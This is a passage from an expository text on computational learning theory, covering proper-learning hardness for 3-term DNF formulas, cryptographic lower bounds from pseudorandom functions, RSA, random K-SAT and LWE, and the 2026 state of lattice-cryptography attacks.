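| Halfspaces, 100 variables | infinite | about 46,000 | one linear program with 101 unknowns |
| Parities, 100 variables | 10³⁰ | 1,479 | 15 million bit operations |
| 3-juntas, 100 variables | 4 × 10⁷ | 443 | 72 million look-ups |
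| Parities, 1,000 variables | 10³⁰¹ | 13,956 | 14 billion bit operations |
| 10-juntas, 1,000 variables | 5 × 10³³¹ | 15,367 | 4 × 10²⁷ look-ups |

The parity of ten variables out of 1,000 is a 10-junta. If the learner knows that the target is a parity, it can find a consistent one in seconds, although there are far more parities than sets of ten variables. It can do so because the set of candidates consistent with the examples always has a short description. For parities, this is at most 1,000 equations. For conjunctions, it includes the list of literals not yet deleted, and for halfspaces it is a region bounded by flat faces. Nobody knows a comparable description for juntas, so the learner has to check the sets of variables one at a time.

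According to Vardi, this enumeration, which takes time n^(O(k)), is the best known method for learning juntas under an arbitrary distribution. If all inputs are equally likely, *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* gives running times of about n^(0.7k) and n^(0.6k) for the fastest known algorithms. These are still not polynomial when k grows with n.

Most of the running time comes from having to use random examples. If the learner could make up records and ask for their labels, it could take two records with different labels, change one of them in half of the bits where they differ, and ask for the new record's label. That label must differ from the label of one of the original two, which leaves a pair with different labels that differ in about half as many bits. With 1,000 variables, ten such questions are enough to isolate one relevant variable. Servedio notes that a method of this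 kind learns any k-junta in time polynomial in n and 2^k.

### The consistency problem and proper learning

For a finite class, any fast method for the consistency problem gives a fast proper learner, as long as the logarithm of the number of candidates is polynomial in n. The learner draws as many examples as the bound for finite classes requires and runs the method on them.

The converse is also true. Suppose we have an efficient proper learner for some class and an arbitrary list of m labelled examples. We use four steps to find out whether any member of the class agrees with all the examples.

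1. Let D be the uniform distribution over the list. Whenever the learner asks for an example, pick one from the list at random.
2. Set ε to 1/(m + 1), and δ to 1/2.
3. Run the learner, and stop it if it exceeds the running time that its guarantee allows.
4. Check the hypothesis, if there is one, against the whole list.

A hypothesis that is wrong on even one example in the list has an error of at least 1/m under D, which is more than ε, so the learner can meet its error limit only by getting every example right. If the class contains a consistent candidate, the learner finds one with probability at least 1/2. If it does not, the learner's guarantee does not apply, and it may return any hypothesis or run forever, but no output can pass the check. The procedure therefore errs only on yes-instances, as the definition of RP requires. Its running time is polynomial because the learner's time is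 polynomial in 1/ε, which is m + 1.

An efficient proper learner thus exists only if some randomized algorithm solves the consistency problem in polynomial time. Pitt and Valiant, in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988), used this link to prove the first results of this type on the limits of learning. The argument requires the learner to succeed under every distribution, because D here is an artificial distribution over a list that somebody may have designed to be difficult. Pitt and Valiant note that their proofs establish infeasibility only for particular distributions, and that the same classes might be learnable under more natural ones.

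If searching were easy in general, in the sense that RP equalled NP, a randomized algorithm could replace the NP oracle that finds a consistent 3-junta in 26 questions. With twenty runs per question, the probability of any wrong answer among the 26 would be below 26 in a million. Pitt and Valiant observed that the same reasoning applies to any class where one can quickly check whether a candidate agrees with an example.

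Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) give the modern version of the statement in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*. A class is NP-enumerable if an efficient algorithm with access to an NP oracle can list its members, and almost every commonly studied class has this property. If RP = NP, a learner can learn any such class in polynomial time, with a number of examples proportional to its VC dimension. Blanc and colleagues also prove a converse for learners limited to few examples.

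Proving that an ordinary class cannot be learned in polynomial time requires assuming, or proving, at least that RP differs from NP. This assumption is often enough to rule out polynomial-time proper learners.

### Three-term DNF formulas

A 3-term DNF formula is an OR of three ANDs. It could describe a disease that takes three forms, each with its own combination of symptoms. Each term is one of 3¹⁰⁰ conjunctions on 100 variables, so there are at most 3³⁰⁰ formulas, and the finite bound requires about 6,700 examples. A search for a single conjunction takes one pass through the sample, but Pitt and Valiant proved that no efficient proper learner exists for formulas with three terms, or even two, unless RP = NP.

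Their proof for three terms turns an instance of the graph 3-colouring problem into a set of labelled examples. A graph is a set of vertices, some pairs of which are joined by edges. The 3-colouring problem asks whether each vertex can be given one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. This problem is NP-complete, which means that it belongs to NP and that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP.

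Given a graph with n vertices, write down the following examples on n bits:

- for each vertex i, a positive example with a 0 in position i and 1s everywhere else
- for each edge between i and j, a negative example with 0s in positions i and j and 1s everywhere else.

For a graph with four vertices and an edge between every pair except 3 and 4, the positive examples are 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110. The negative examples are 0011, 0101, 1001, 0110 and 1010. This graph has a 3-colouring: vertex 1 is red, vertex 2 is green, and vertices 3 and 4 are blue.

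Juba and Lu (2015) prove that a 3-term DNF formula fits the examples exactly when the graph has a 3-colouring. Given a colouring, the formula has one term for each colour, the AND of all variables whose vertices do not have that colour. In the four-vertex graph, the red term is x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄, the green term is x₁ AND x₃ AND x₄, and the blue term is x₁ AND x₂. The example for a vertex has its only 0 in that vertex's variable, which the term for its colour omits, so that term accepts the example. The example for an edge has 0s in the variables for its two ends. A term accepts it only if the term omits both variables, which would mean that both ends have the same colour. A proper colouring has no such edge, so all three terms reject every negative example.

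Any 3-term DNF formula that fits the examples gives a colouring, with its three terms named red, green and blue. Each vertex has a positive example, which at least one term accepts, and the vertex takes the colour of such a term. Suppose an edge joined two vertices i and j of the same colour. One term T would then accept both of their examples. T cannot contain xᵢ, which is 0 in vertex i's example, or NOT xᵢ, which is false in vertex j's example, so T does not depend on bit i. But the edge example differs from vertex j's example only in bit i, so T would accept the edge example too, although its label is 0. This contradicts the assumption that the formula fits.

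An efficient proper learner for 3-term DNF formulas could be used to decide whether a graph has a 3-colouring. The method is to write down the graph's examples, run the learner on the uniform distribution over them with ε below one divided by their number, and check whether the formula it returns fits them all. If the four-vertex graph gained an edge between 3 and 4, for instance, it would no longer have a 3-colouring, and no 3-term DNF formula would fit its ten examples. The method would solve an NP-complete problem in randomized polynomial time, so RP would equal NP.

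The reduction for two colours must start from a different problem, because it is easy to decide whether a graph has a 2-colouring. Pitt and Valiant used the problem of giving each element one of two colours so that no set in a given list has only one colour, where the sets can be any size. This problem is NP-complete, and the same encoding, with a 0 for each member of the set, reduces it to the problem for 2-term formulas.

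Allowing the learner a few extra terms does not make the search tractable. Pitt and Valiant showed that, for k of at least 4, no efficient learner for k-term formulas exists unless RP = NP, even if its answer may have up to 2k − 3 terms. For example, learning 4-term formulas is still hard if the answer may have five terms. According to Servedio, later work showed that 2-term formulas are hard to learn even if the answer may have any fixed number of terms and need only be slightly more accurate than guessing.

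The weaker goal of finding a single AND that accepts half of the positive examples and almost none of the negative ones is also hard, as the graph encoding shows. An AND that rejects every edge example can accept the examples of two vertices only if no edge joins them, so the vertices whose examples it accepts form an independent set, a group with no edges inside it. Deciding whether a graph has an independent set containing half of its vertices is NP-complete. The search is hard even though a DNF formula with one term per vertex fits the examples perfectly.

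Independent sets also explain why noise makes the search for halfspaces much harder. Blum (2018), in *Computational Hardness of Learning*, swaps 0s and 1s in the graph encoding, adds the all-zero record as a negative example, and repeats each negative example so often that getting it wrong adds more mistakes than getting every positive example wrong. A halfspace that gets all the negative examples right must reject the all-zero record, so its threshold t is above 0. If it accepted two vertices joined by an edge, each would have weight at least t, so their sum would also be at least t and the halfspace would wrongly accept the edge example. The halfspace with the fewest mistakes therefore accepts a largest independent set, and finding it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Linear programming finds a halfspace that makes no mistakes if there is one, but otherwise it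 is not guaranteed to find the best one.

### Searching a larger space

The hardness result for 3-term DNF formulas applies only to a learner whose answer has to be in that form. As with two terms, the distributive law turns such a formula into an AND of clauses, with one clause for each way of picking a literal from each of the three terms:

The formula T₁ OR T₂ OR T₃ is equivalent to the AND of all clauses (a OR b OR c), where a is a literal from T₁, b from T₂ and c from T₃.

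Any 3-term DNF formula can be rewritten as a 3-CNF formula, an AND of clauses with at most three literals each. Pitt and Valiant credit Ravi Boppana with observing that this makes 3-term DNF formulas learnable. The learner treats each clause as a new variable and runs the elimination algorithm on these variables. With n original variables, there are at most (2n)³ clauses of three literals, or 8 million when n is 100.

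The new variables depend strongly on one another, since each is a function of the same 100 bits. The elimination algorithm works under every distribution, including the one the translation produces, so this dependence is not a problem.

The larger space is easier to search because it contains simple formulas that fit the difficult samples. For any graph, the AND of the clauses (xᵢ OR xⱼ) over all edges is consistent with the examples made from that graph. Each vertex example has only one 0, so it satisfies every clause, and each edge example violates the clause for its own edge. This formula exists whether or not the graph has a 3-colouring, so finding it does not show whether the graph has one.

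The drawback is that the bound on the number of examples is much larger. There are 2^(8,000,000) ways to choose a set of clauses, so the finite bound at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 is about 111 million examples, compared with about 6,700 for 3-term DNF formulas. The count of (2n)³ clauses is higher than necessary because it includes each clause in several orders and some clauses that mention the same variable twice. Only 1,293,600 clauses have three different variables, and these are enough to express every 3-CNF formula. Using this number reduces the bound to about 18 million.

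Much of the remaining gap is unavoidable for a learner that uses only the fact that some 3-CNF formula fits. Among the 161,700 records with exactly three 0s, an OR of three variables is false only on the record whose 0s are in those three positions, so 3-CNF formulas can label these records in any way. The VC dimension is therefore at least 161,700, and the lower bound (d − 1)/(32ε) is about 101,000 examples. This leaves open whether another efficient learner could use the three-term structure to learn from fewer examples. Servedio notes that an algorithm polynomial in both n and the number of terms k is conceivable, but that n^(O(k)) is still the best known running time for constant k, four decades after Valiant's paper.

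If labelled examples are cheap, the 3-CNF space is the better choice. With the crude clause count and 111 million examples, elimination takes at most about 9 × 10¹⁴ checks, or about ten days at a billion checks a second. The better clause count reduces this to 2.3 × 10¹³ checks, or about six and a half hours. If each label requires an expensive medical test, 6,700 examples may be affordable but 18 million are not, so the smaller space is attractive despite the hard search. That search is NP-hard in the worst case, but a general-purpose solver may still find a short formula for the sample at hand, particularly if there are few variables.

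A real problem may need far fewer examples than the bounds require, so a designer does not have to make this choice from the bounds alone. Elimination is fast, so it makes sense to set aside 93 labelled records and run it on the rest of the sample. If the resulting formula gets all 93 right, the designer can accept it at an error of 5%, as with a rule written down before seeing any data. If it gets any wrong, the designer can collect more data or turn to the smaller space.

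The form of the answer may also matter in applications where people must understand the rule, a concern Pitt and Valiant raise. A doctor can read a formula with three terms, while the 3-CNF hypothesis may contain hundreds of thousands of clauses.

The approach becomes impractical as the number of terms grows. A 10-term formula on 100 variables needs clauses of ten literals, and a crude count gives about 10²³ such clauses.

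Enlarging the hypothesis space makes the search easier for other classes too. Pitt and Valiant proved that proper learning is hard for rules such as "at least 5 of these 12 features are present", where the learner must find which features count and how many are needed. These rules are halfspaces with weights of 0 or 1, so a learner that may use arbitrary weights can find a consistent halfspace by linear programming. For 100 variables, the larger space raises the example bound from about 1,600 to about 46,000.

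Adding new variables also works with the other fast procedures. Gaussian elimination over all products of up to k variables learns polynomials of degree k modulo 2. Linear programming over the same products learns rules that compare a polynomial with a threshold. According to Servedio, the fastest known algorithm for DNF formulas with a polynomial number of terms uses linear programming in this way. Every such formula is equivalent to a threshold on a polynomial of degree n^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors, so the running time is roughly 2^(n^(1/3)), which is far below 2ⁿ but not polynomial.

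For some simple classes, nobody has found a larger hypothesis space that makes the search tractable. One example is the class of ANDs of two halfspaces. Finding a member of this class consistent with the examples is NP-hard, and Blum notes that no trick like the one for 3-term DNF formulas is known. This hardness result does not show that the class is hard to learn. As Kearns and Valiant point out in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, a proof that one form of hypothesis is hard to find leaves open whether another form is easy to find, and ruling out every form has so far required assumptions stronger than RP ≠ NP.

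## When no polynomial-time search exists

The graph-colouring argument applies only to learners that must answer with a 3-term formula. To rule out learners that can answer in any form, a proof has to show that no polynomial-time algorithm can predict the labels. Researchers call such results representation-independent. Cryptography is a natural source of them, because a good cipher stops an eavesdropper from learning to read the next message, however many earlier ones they have seen.

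### Pseudorandom functions

A pseudorandom function family contains one function for each possible secret key. Anyone who has the key can compute its function quickly. Without the key, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the function from a truly random one, whose value on each input comes from a separate coin toss, even if the algorithm can query the function on inputs of its choice. One output bit of the AES cipher under a secret key is a practical candidate. According to Servedio, Valiant noted in 1984 that such families take few examples to learn but are computationally hard to learn.

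With a 128-bit key, the family has 2¹²⁸ members, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound for finite classes gives

(1/0.05)(128 ln 2 + ln 100) ≈ 1,867 examples.

That is fewer than the 2,290 examples needed for conjunctions on 100 variables, which the elimination algorithm learns in one pass. A learner with unlimited time could try every key and return one that fits the examples, but at 10¹⁸ keys a second this would take about 11 trillion years.

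A polynomial-time learner would break the family. Suppose a box contains either a member of the family or a truly random function on 128-bit inputs. The following procedure uses the learner to determine which.

1. Draw random inputs, ask the box for their labels, and give the pairs to the learner with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. Stop the learner if it exceeds its time limit.
2. Draw 100 fresh inputs and ask the box for their labels.
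3. Evaluate the learner's hypothesis on the fresh inputs and count how many labels it gets right.
4. Answer "pseudorandom" if the count is at least 75, and "random" otherwise.

If the box contains a member of the family, the hypothesis has an error of at most 5% with probability 99%, and it gets about 95 of the 100 labels right. If the function is truly random, the fresh labels are coin tosses independent of the training sample, so any hypothesis gets about 50 right and reaches 75 with a probability below one in a million. The procedure therefore distinguishes the family from truly random functions, which the definition of a pseudorandom function rules out, so the learner cannot exist.

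The inputs in this argument are uniformly random, so the class is hard even under the simplest distribution. It would still be hard if the learner could choose its inputs, since the procedure could pass those queries on to the box. It would also be hard if the hypothesis had to be right only 51% of the time, since 100,000 fresh inputs would be enough to distinguish it from guessing.

One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Most cryptography requires at least that they exist. If they do, pseudorandom functions also exist, and no polynomial-time algorithm learns the class of polynomial-size circuits, even though a polynomial number of examples is enough to determine a good hypothesis.

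The third step works only because the limit on running time also covers evaluating the hypothesis. Otherwise, a learner could return its 1,867 examples with an instruction to try every key as its hypothesis. Labelling 100 fresh inputs would then take trillions of years, so the procedure would not break the cryptography. If evaluation time did not count, every class with polynomial sample complexity would be learnable in polynomial time.

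Proving this gap between data and computation would also prove that RP differs from NP. If RP equalled NP, the bit-by-bit search that finds a consistent 3-junta with 26 questions could use 128 questions to find a key, and pseudorandom functions would not exist. It is not known whether pseudorandom functions must exist if RP differs from NP. The two classes could differ because of rare hard instances that nobody knows how to generate, and cryptography needs a way to generate hard instances.

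### Learning to decrypt

Polynomial-size circuits are a very rich class. A hardness result for a simpler class is more informative, because it also applies to every class that contains the simpler one. Kearns and Valiant found simpler hard classes using public-key cryptosystems, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt it.

An eavesdropper can generate examples of the decryption function without knowing the key. The eavesdropper chooses a message, encrypts it, and records the ciphertext as the input and the message as its label. If decryption were learnable from such examples, they could learn to read everyone else's messages.

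Servedio illustrates this with the RSA cryptosystem. The public key is a number N, the product of two secret primes, and the encryption of x is the remainder when x³ is divided by N. Take N = 5 × 11 = 55. The message 7 is encrypted as 13, the remainder when 7³ = 343 is divided by 55. The owner knows the primes and computes the decryption exponent (2 × 4 × 10 + 1)/3 = 27. Dividing 13²⁷ by 55 leaves 7, the original message. In practice N has hundreds of digits, and the assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm can find cube roots of random numbers modulo N without the primes. A concept must have a one-bit output, so each bit of the message is a separate target function. A learner that predicted every bit accurately enough would recover the whole message.

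Raising a number to a large power takes a long chain of multiplications, which seems to need deep circuits. Kearns and Valiant avoided this by moving most of the work into the input. Instead of 13 alone, the learner receives the remainders of 13, 13², 13⁴, 13⁸ and 13¹⁶, which are 13, 4, 16, 36 and 31. Since 27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, the target only has to multiply four entries of the list:

31 × 36 × 4 × 13 leaves the remainder 7.

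Anyone can compute the list from 13, so the longer input doesn't make learning easier. But a circuit of logarithmic depth can do the multiplication, and such circuits are equivalent to Boolean formulas of polynomial size. So under the RSA assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm learns Boolean formulas. Kearns and Valiant proved the same for finite automata, machines that read the input one symbol at a time and have a limited number of states, under similar assumptions. These results apply only to learners on ordinary computers, because a large quantum computer could factor N.

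### DNF formulas and random K-SAT

Decryption seems too complicated for a short DNF formula to compute, and for decades there was no evidence that improper learning of DNF formulas was hard. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013), in *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity*, pointed out that a proof that a class is hard to learn can choose a different distribution for each learner, whereas a cryptosystem needs a single distribution that defeats every attacker.

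Their original assumption covered many kinds of constraint, and Servedio reports that Allen and co-authors soon refuted it with an efficient algorithm. *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) replaced it with an assumption about one well-studied problem, random K-SAT. A K-SAT formula is an AND of clauses, each an OR of K literals. A random formula with enough clauses is almost certainly unsatisfiable. For example, any given setting of 1,000 variables satisfies a random 3-literal clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings that satisfy 6,000 such clauses is below 10^(−46).

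Certifying that a particular formula is unsatisfiable is much harder. A refutation algorithm must output "unsatisfiable" on almost all random formulas but never on a satisfiable one. More clauses make this easier, and the best known polynomial-time methods for 3-SAT need on the order of n^1.5 clauses for n variables, or about 32,000 when n is 1,000. For larger K they need about n^(K/2). The assumption is that for every exponent d there is some K for which no polynomial-time algorithm refutes random K-SAT formulas with n^d clauses.

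A DNF learner would violate this assumption. The reduction builds a list of labelled examples from a K-SAT formula that is either satisfiable or random. A coin toss decides how each example is made. On heads, the input is the next t clauses of the formula and the label is 0. On tails, the input is t new random clauses and the label is 1.

If the formula is random, both kinds of group look the same and the labels are random. If some setting ψ satisfies the formula, the rule "1 if ψ violates at least one clause in the group" is right on every group labelled 0 and nearly every group labelled 1. With K = 3 and t = 100, about one random group in 630,000 contains no violated clause.

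This rule is a DNF formula with t terms. Each clause can be encoded as 2n bits that record which literals appear in it. The setting ψ violates the clause exactly when the bits for the literals that ψ makes true are all 0, which is an AND of negated bits. The rule is the OR of these terms over the t clauses. For exceptions to stay rare in a list of any polynomial length, t must grow faster than log n, so the result covers DNF formulas with slightly more than log n terms.

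*On Learning versus Refutation* (Vadhan, 2017) describes the last step, which is to run the learner. If the learner needs m examples, the list should contain 10m. The learner trains on m random draws from the list and predicts the label of one more draw. If the labels are coin tosses, it can do better than guessing only when the last draw repeats an earlier one. That happens at most one time in ten, so the learner is right at most 55% of the time. If the formula is satisfiable, it is right at least two thirds of the time. Repeating the test separates the two cases.

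Vadhan also proved the converse, that an algorithm able to tell true labels from coin tosses on lists of n examples can be turned into a learner. If the true labels in a list are replaced with coin tosses one at a time, starting from the end, the algorithm's behaviour must change at some point. To predict the label of a new input, the learner puts it at a random position in a list, with true labels before it and coin tosses from that position on. If the algorithm behaves as it does on random labels, the learner guesses the opposite of the new input's toss, and otherwise it guesses the toss itself. The guess is right with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(6n).

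For 1,000 examples, this advantage is only 0.017 percentage points, but it is enough because Robert Schapire's boosting method combines many hypotheses slightly better than guessing into an accurate one. Boosting also strengthens every hardness result for improper learners. If no polynomial-time algorithm learns a class accurately under every distribution, then for any constant c, none achieves an error of 1/2 − 1/n^c under every distribution either.

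According to Vadhan, even the strongest plausible form of the K-SAT assumption gives at best a quasi-polynomial lower bound, such as n^(log n), on the time needed to learn DNF formulas. The fastest known algorithm takes roughly 2^(n^(1/3)). The October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables, does not contradict the K-SAT assumption, since the new algorithms still take more than polynomial time.

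### Juntas and noisy linear equations

Gaussian elimination learns parity functions from exact labels because each example is a linear equation in the secret. Learning with errors (LWE) is the same problem in arithmetic modulo a larger number q, with a small random error added to each equation. For example, if q = 17 and the secret is (3, 5), the coefficients (2, 4) give 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26, which is 9 modulo 17. An error of 1 changes this to 10. Elimination multiplies equations by large numbers and adds them, so the errors grow until they hide the answer. In the version cryptographers use most, the task is only to distinguish a list of such equations from one with uniformly random right-hand sides.

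LWE has unusually good support for a cryptographic assumption. *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (Regev, 2024; first appeared in 2005) showed that an efficient algorithm for typical LWE instances would give an efficient quantum algorithm for the hardest instances of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is approximating the length of a lattice's shortest nonzero vector.

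Vardi used LWE in November 2026 to prove lower bounds for juntas. In his version, n is the number of unknowns, q is n², the errors are of order √n, and the number of equations is of order n log n. He considers two assumptions:

- The stronger one is that no randomized algorithm running in time 2^(o(n)), meaning less than exponential in n, distinguishes the equations from random ones.
- The weaker one excludes only algorithms that run in time 2^(O(n^β)), for one fixed β between 1/2 and 1.

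The proof uses Regev's LWE-based encryption scheme. The secret key is the solution s, and the public key is the list of noisy equations. The sender encrypts a bit by adding up a random subset of the equations, then adding q/2 to the right-hand side if the bit is 1. The ciphertext is the resulting equation, with coefficients u and right-hand side w. The owner of the secret key decrypts it by computing w − ⟨u, s⟩, which is a small error if the bit is 0 and close to q/2 if it is 1. As with RSA, anyone can produce labelled examples of decryption.

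Decryption depends on all n coefficients in u, so it is not yet a junta. Vardi again moves work into the input. He cuts u into blocks of t coefficients and, for each block, writes out a table of the results for every possible value of the matching part of the secret. The real secret determines which entry to read in each table, and that position is the same for every input. Decryption therefore reads only w and one entry per table.

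With n = 512 and blocks of a single coefficient, there are 512 tables of 262,144 entries each. Using blocks of two halves the number of tables to 256 but increases the size of each to about 69 billion entries. Longer blocks thus give a junta with fewer relevant variables among many more irrelevant ones. Rounding the entries reduces the number of relevant bits further, and decryption still works because the two possible results are far apart.

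A junta learner trained on these examples would predict the bit in a fresh ciphertext. If the public key consisted of random equations instead, the ciphertext would contain almost no information about the bit, so the learner would be right only about half the time. Its accuracy would therefore distinguish LWE equations from random ones.

The running time follows from the sizes. Let N be the total number of variables and k the number of relevant ones. Up to a constant factor, the construction handles an LWE problem with

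n = k log N / (log k · log log N)

unknowns. For k = log N, this is (log N / log log N)². An algorithm that takes time 2^(o(n)) is then one that takes time N^(o(log N / (log log N)²)), and the stronger assumption rules it out for (log N)-juntas. It also rules it out for decision trees with N leaves, which test one variable at a time and can represent every such junta. Exhaustive search takes time N^(O(log N)), so the two exponents differ only by a factor of (log log N)². Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson had shown in 2010 that these juntas are hard to learn, but under two assumptions that they introduced themselves.

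The bound is asymptotic and gives no useful limit at small sizes. For N = 1,000, log N is about 10 and (log log N)² is about 11, so the exponent is below 1 even before counting the unspecified constant. The century of look-ups for 10-juntas on 1,000 variables is therefore still only an estimate for one algorithm.

### Where LWE stands in late 2026

AI systems and cryptographers attacked lattice problems heavily in 2026. How an attack affects Vardi's assumptions depends on the kind of lattice it covers. Much deployed cryptography uses structured lattices, whose equations follow an algebraic pattern that makes them compact and fast to use. Vardi's lattices are unstructured because their coefficients are uniformly random.

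On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by one of its Claude models, that solves some structured versions of LWE in time n^(O(log n)). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, notes that Anthropic reported no faster attack of any kind on mainstream cryptosystems with unstructured lattices, and that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theoretical basis of those cryptosystems. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) explains that the speed-up appears only at sizes far above those of deployed systems. Vardi's assumptions exclude only ordinary randomized algorithms, so even a quantum attack on unstructured LWE would not contradict them.

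The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis led to slightly subexponential attacks that need no quantum computer, again on structured lattices. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), an expository draft that ChatGPT wrote under Smart's direction, derives one by encoding the equations as a network and applying the new algorithm to it. The attack's running time depends on the size of the network, and a structured instance takes only about n numbers to write down, while an unstructured one has more than n² coefficients.

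Lin and Vasudevan (2026), in *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples*, come closer to Vardi's setting with an algorithm that solves unstructured LWE in time 2^(O(n/ln ln n)). This is less than exponential, but the algorithm works only if the errors stay below a limit that grows more slowly than any power of n, and Vardi's errors are of order √n. Extending it to errors of that size would make the stronger assumption false. The weaker one would be unaffected, because n/ln ln n eventually exceeds n^β for every β below 1, and it would still imply that (log N)-juntas have no polynomial-time learner.

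Two other events of 2026 matter less. Daniel Simon announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems, but Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved in August that it cannot work, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026). In December the US National Security Agency urged a faster move to new encryption. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the request was due to weaknesses unrelated to the published lattice papers. As of 5 December, there was no public record of a practical break of any encryption in use.

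### Halfspaces with noisy labels

Noise makes LWE hard, and it similarly makes halfspaces hard to learn. Finding the halfspace with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, but an improper learner can return any hypothesis that predicts about as well as the best halfspace.

Amit Daniely gave evidence in 2016 that this is hard too, and Blum describes the result. It relies on an assumption about k-XOR, a problem in which each constraint fixes whether the sum of k chosen variables is odd or even. If some setting of the variables satisfies all the constraints, Gaussian elimination finds it. In a random formula with 100 variables and 10,000 constraints, the probability that any setting satisfies 60% of them is below e^(−130). Daniely assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish random formulas from formulas in which some setting satisfies 90% of the constraints, as long as the number of constraints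 is well below n^(k/2), where n is the number of variables. The best known polynomial-time method needs about n^(k/2) constraints.

So no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell coin-toss labels from labels that some halfspace gets 90% right. The same holds for 99%, or any fixed percentage below 100. In medicine, for example, a simple points system for risk might be right for 99% of patients, while no efficient learning method could be guaranteed to do noticeably better than guessing. With 100 variables, a learner with unlimited time would need only on the order of (101 + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples, because the VC dimension of halfspaces is then 101.

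The hardness of DNF formulas gives a weaker result of this kind with a short proof. Suppose a DNF formula with 20 terms determines the labels, and half of the examples are positive. Each positive example satisfies at least one term, so some term accepts at least a twentieth of the positive examples and no negative ones. Used alone, this term is wrong on at most 95% of the positive examples, which is 47.5% of all examples.

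An agnostic learner for conjunctions with ε = 1.25% would therefore return a hypothesis with an error of at most 48.75%. (If the labels are clearly unbalanced, always guessing the more common one already beats 50%.) Boosting would turn this small advantage into an accurate learner for DNF formulas, which the K-SAT assumption rules out. Every conjunction is also a halfspace; for example, "x₁ AND x₂ AND NOT x₃" is the rule x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 2. An agnostic learner for halfspaces would do at least as well as the best conjunction, up to ε, so the same assumption rules it out too. Both classes can be learned in polynomial time when one member fits every label.

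### Why the proofs do not start from NP-hardness

All these results for improper learners assume that some problem is hard on typical instances, which is a stronger assumption than RP ≠ NP. The colouring argument shows why. It fails against improper learners because an AND of clauses fits the examples from every graph. To work against them, the reduction would have to turn a single worst-case instance, a graph without a colouring, into examples whose labels no efficient algorithm can predict.

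Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao showed in 2008 that a large class of reductions, including the kind normally used in NP-completeness proofs, cannot do this unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes, starting with P and NP, in which each level contains the one below it and can use it as an oracle. Most complexity theorists expect every level to be strictly larger than the one before. A collapse would mean that the sequence stops growing at some point.

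The barrier applies to some methods of proof but not to all reductions, and it is not evidence that improper learning is easy. Blanc and colleagues avoided it by limiting the number of examples the learner may use.

### How to read a hardness claim

A claim that a class is "hard to learn" is incomplete unless it states which learners and distributions it covers and what it assumes, because the results above differ in all three.

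| Class | Learners excluded | Distribution | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-term DNF formulas | proper | uniform over a list built from a graph | RP ≠ NP |
| Polynomial-size circuits | all, even those that choose inputs | uniform | one-way functions exist |
| Boolean formulas | all that use random examples | random RSA ciphertexts, expanded | cube roots modulo N are hard |
| DNF formulas with slightly more than log n terms | all that use random examples | uniform over a list built from a K-SAT formula | random K-SAT is hard to refute |
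| (log N)-juntas | all that use random examples | expanded LWE ciphertexts | LWE is hard |
| Halfspaces right on 90% of labels | all that use random examples | depends on the learner | random k-XOR is hard |

If a result rules out only proper learners, the designer can try a larger search space. No search space will help if the result also rules out improper learners, but another source of information might. For example, a learner that can ask for the labels of records it makes up can learn k-juntas in time polynomial in N and 2^k, which is polynomial in N when k = log N. Even this kind of learner cannot learn pseudorandom functions in polynomial time.

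In most rows the distribution is artificial. A hospital's patient records are unlikely to resemble encodings of K-SAT clauses or tables of LWE ciphertexts, so hardness under those distributions does not show that the hospital's learning problem is hard. Vardi leaves open whether (log N)-juntas are hard to learn when all inputs are equally likely. This question matters because exhaustive search is not the best method in that case.

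A hardness result is more likely to last if it rests on a weaker assumption. When Allen and co-authors refuted the constraint assumption of 2013, the theorems that depended on it lost their support, but the refutation did not make the classes learnable. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz recovered several of the results from the weaker K-SAT assumption. A polynomial-time learner for (log N)-juntas under every distribution would also give a subexponential attack on LWE, so cryptographers would probably check any claimed proof.

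## Using more examples to save computing time

Finding a consistent 3-term DNF formula needs about 6,700 examples but is NP-hard. Finding a consistent 3-CNF formula is fast, but the bound on the number of examples is about 18 million. According to Blanc and colleagues, Blumer and co-authors ended their 1989 paper on the VC dimension by suggesting that "interesting general trade-offs" between sample size and computing effort might exist.

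The DNF example does not prove a trade-off between examples and computing time. It compares two known algorithms, and someone may yet find a fast learner that needs only a few thousand examples. To prove a trade-off, one has to construct a class that a fast learner can learn from many examples but no fast learner can learn from few. Pseudorandom functions are not such a class, because no polynomial-time learner can predict them from any polynomial number of examples.

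### Hiding a key in rare examples

Decatur, Goldreich and Ron constructed the first such classes in *Computational Sample Complexity* (1997). In a simplified version, each concept has a secret 128-bit key. On 999 inputs out of 1,000, the label is the output of a pseudorandom function with that key. On the rest, the label is one bit of the key, and the input shows which bit. All inputs are equally likely.

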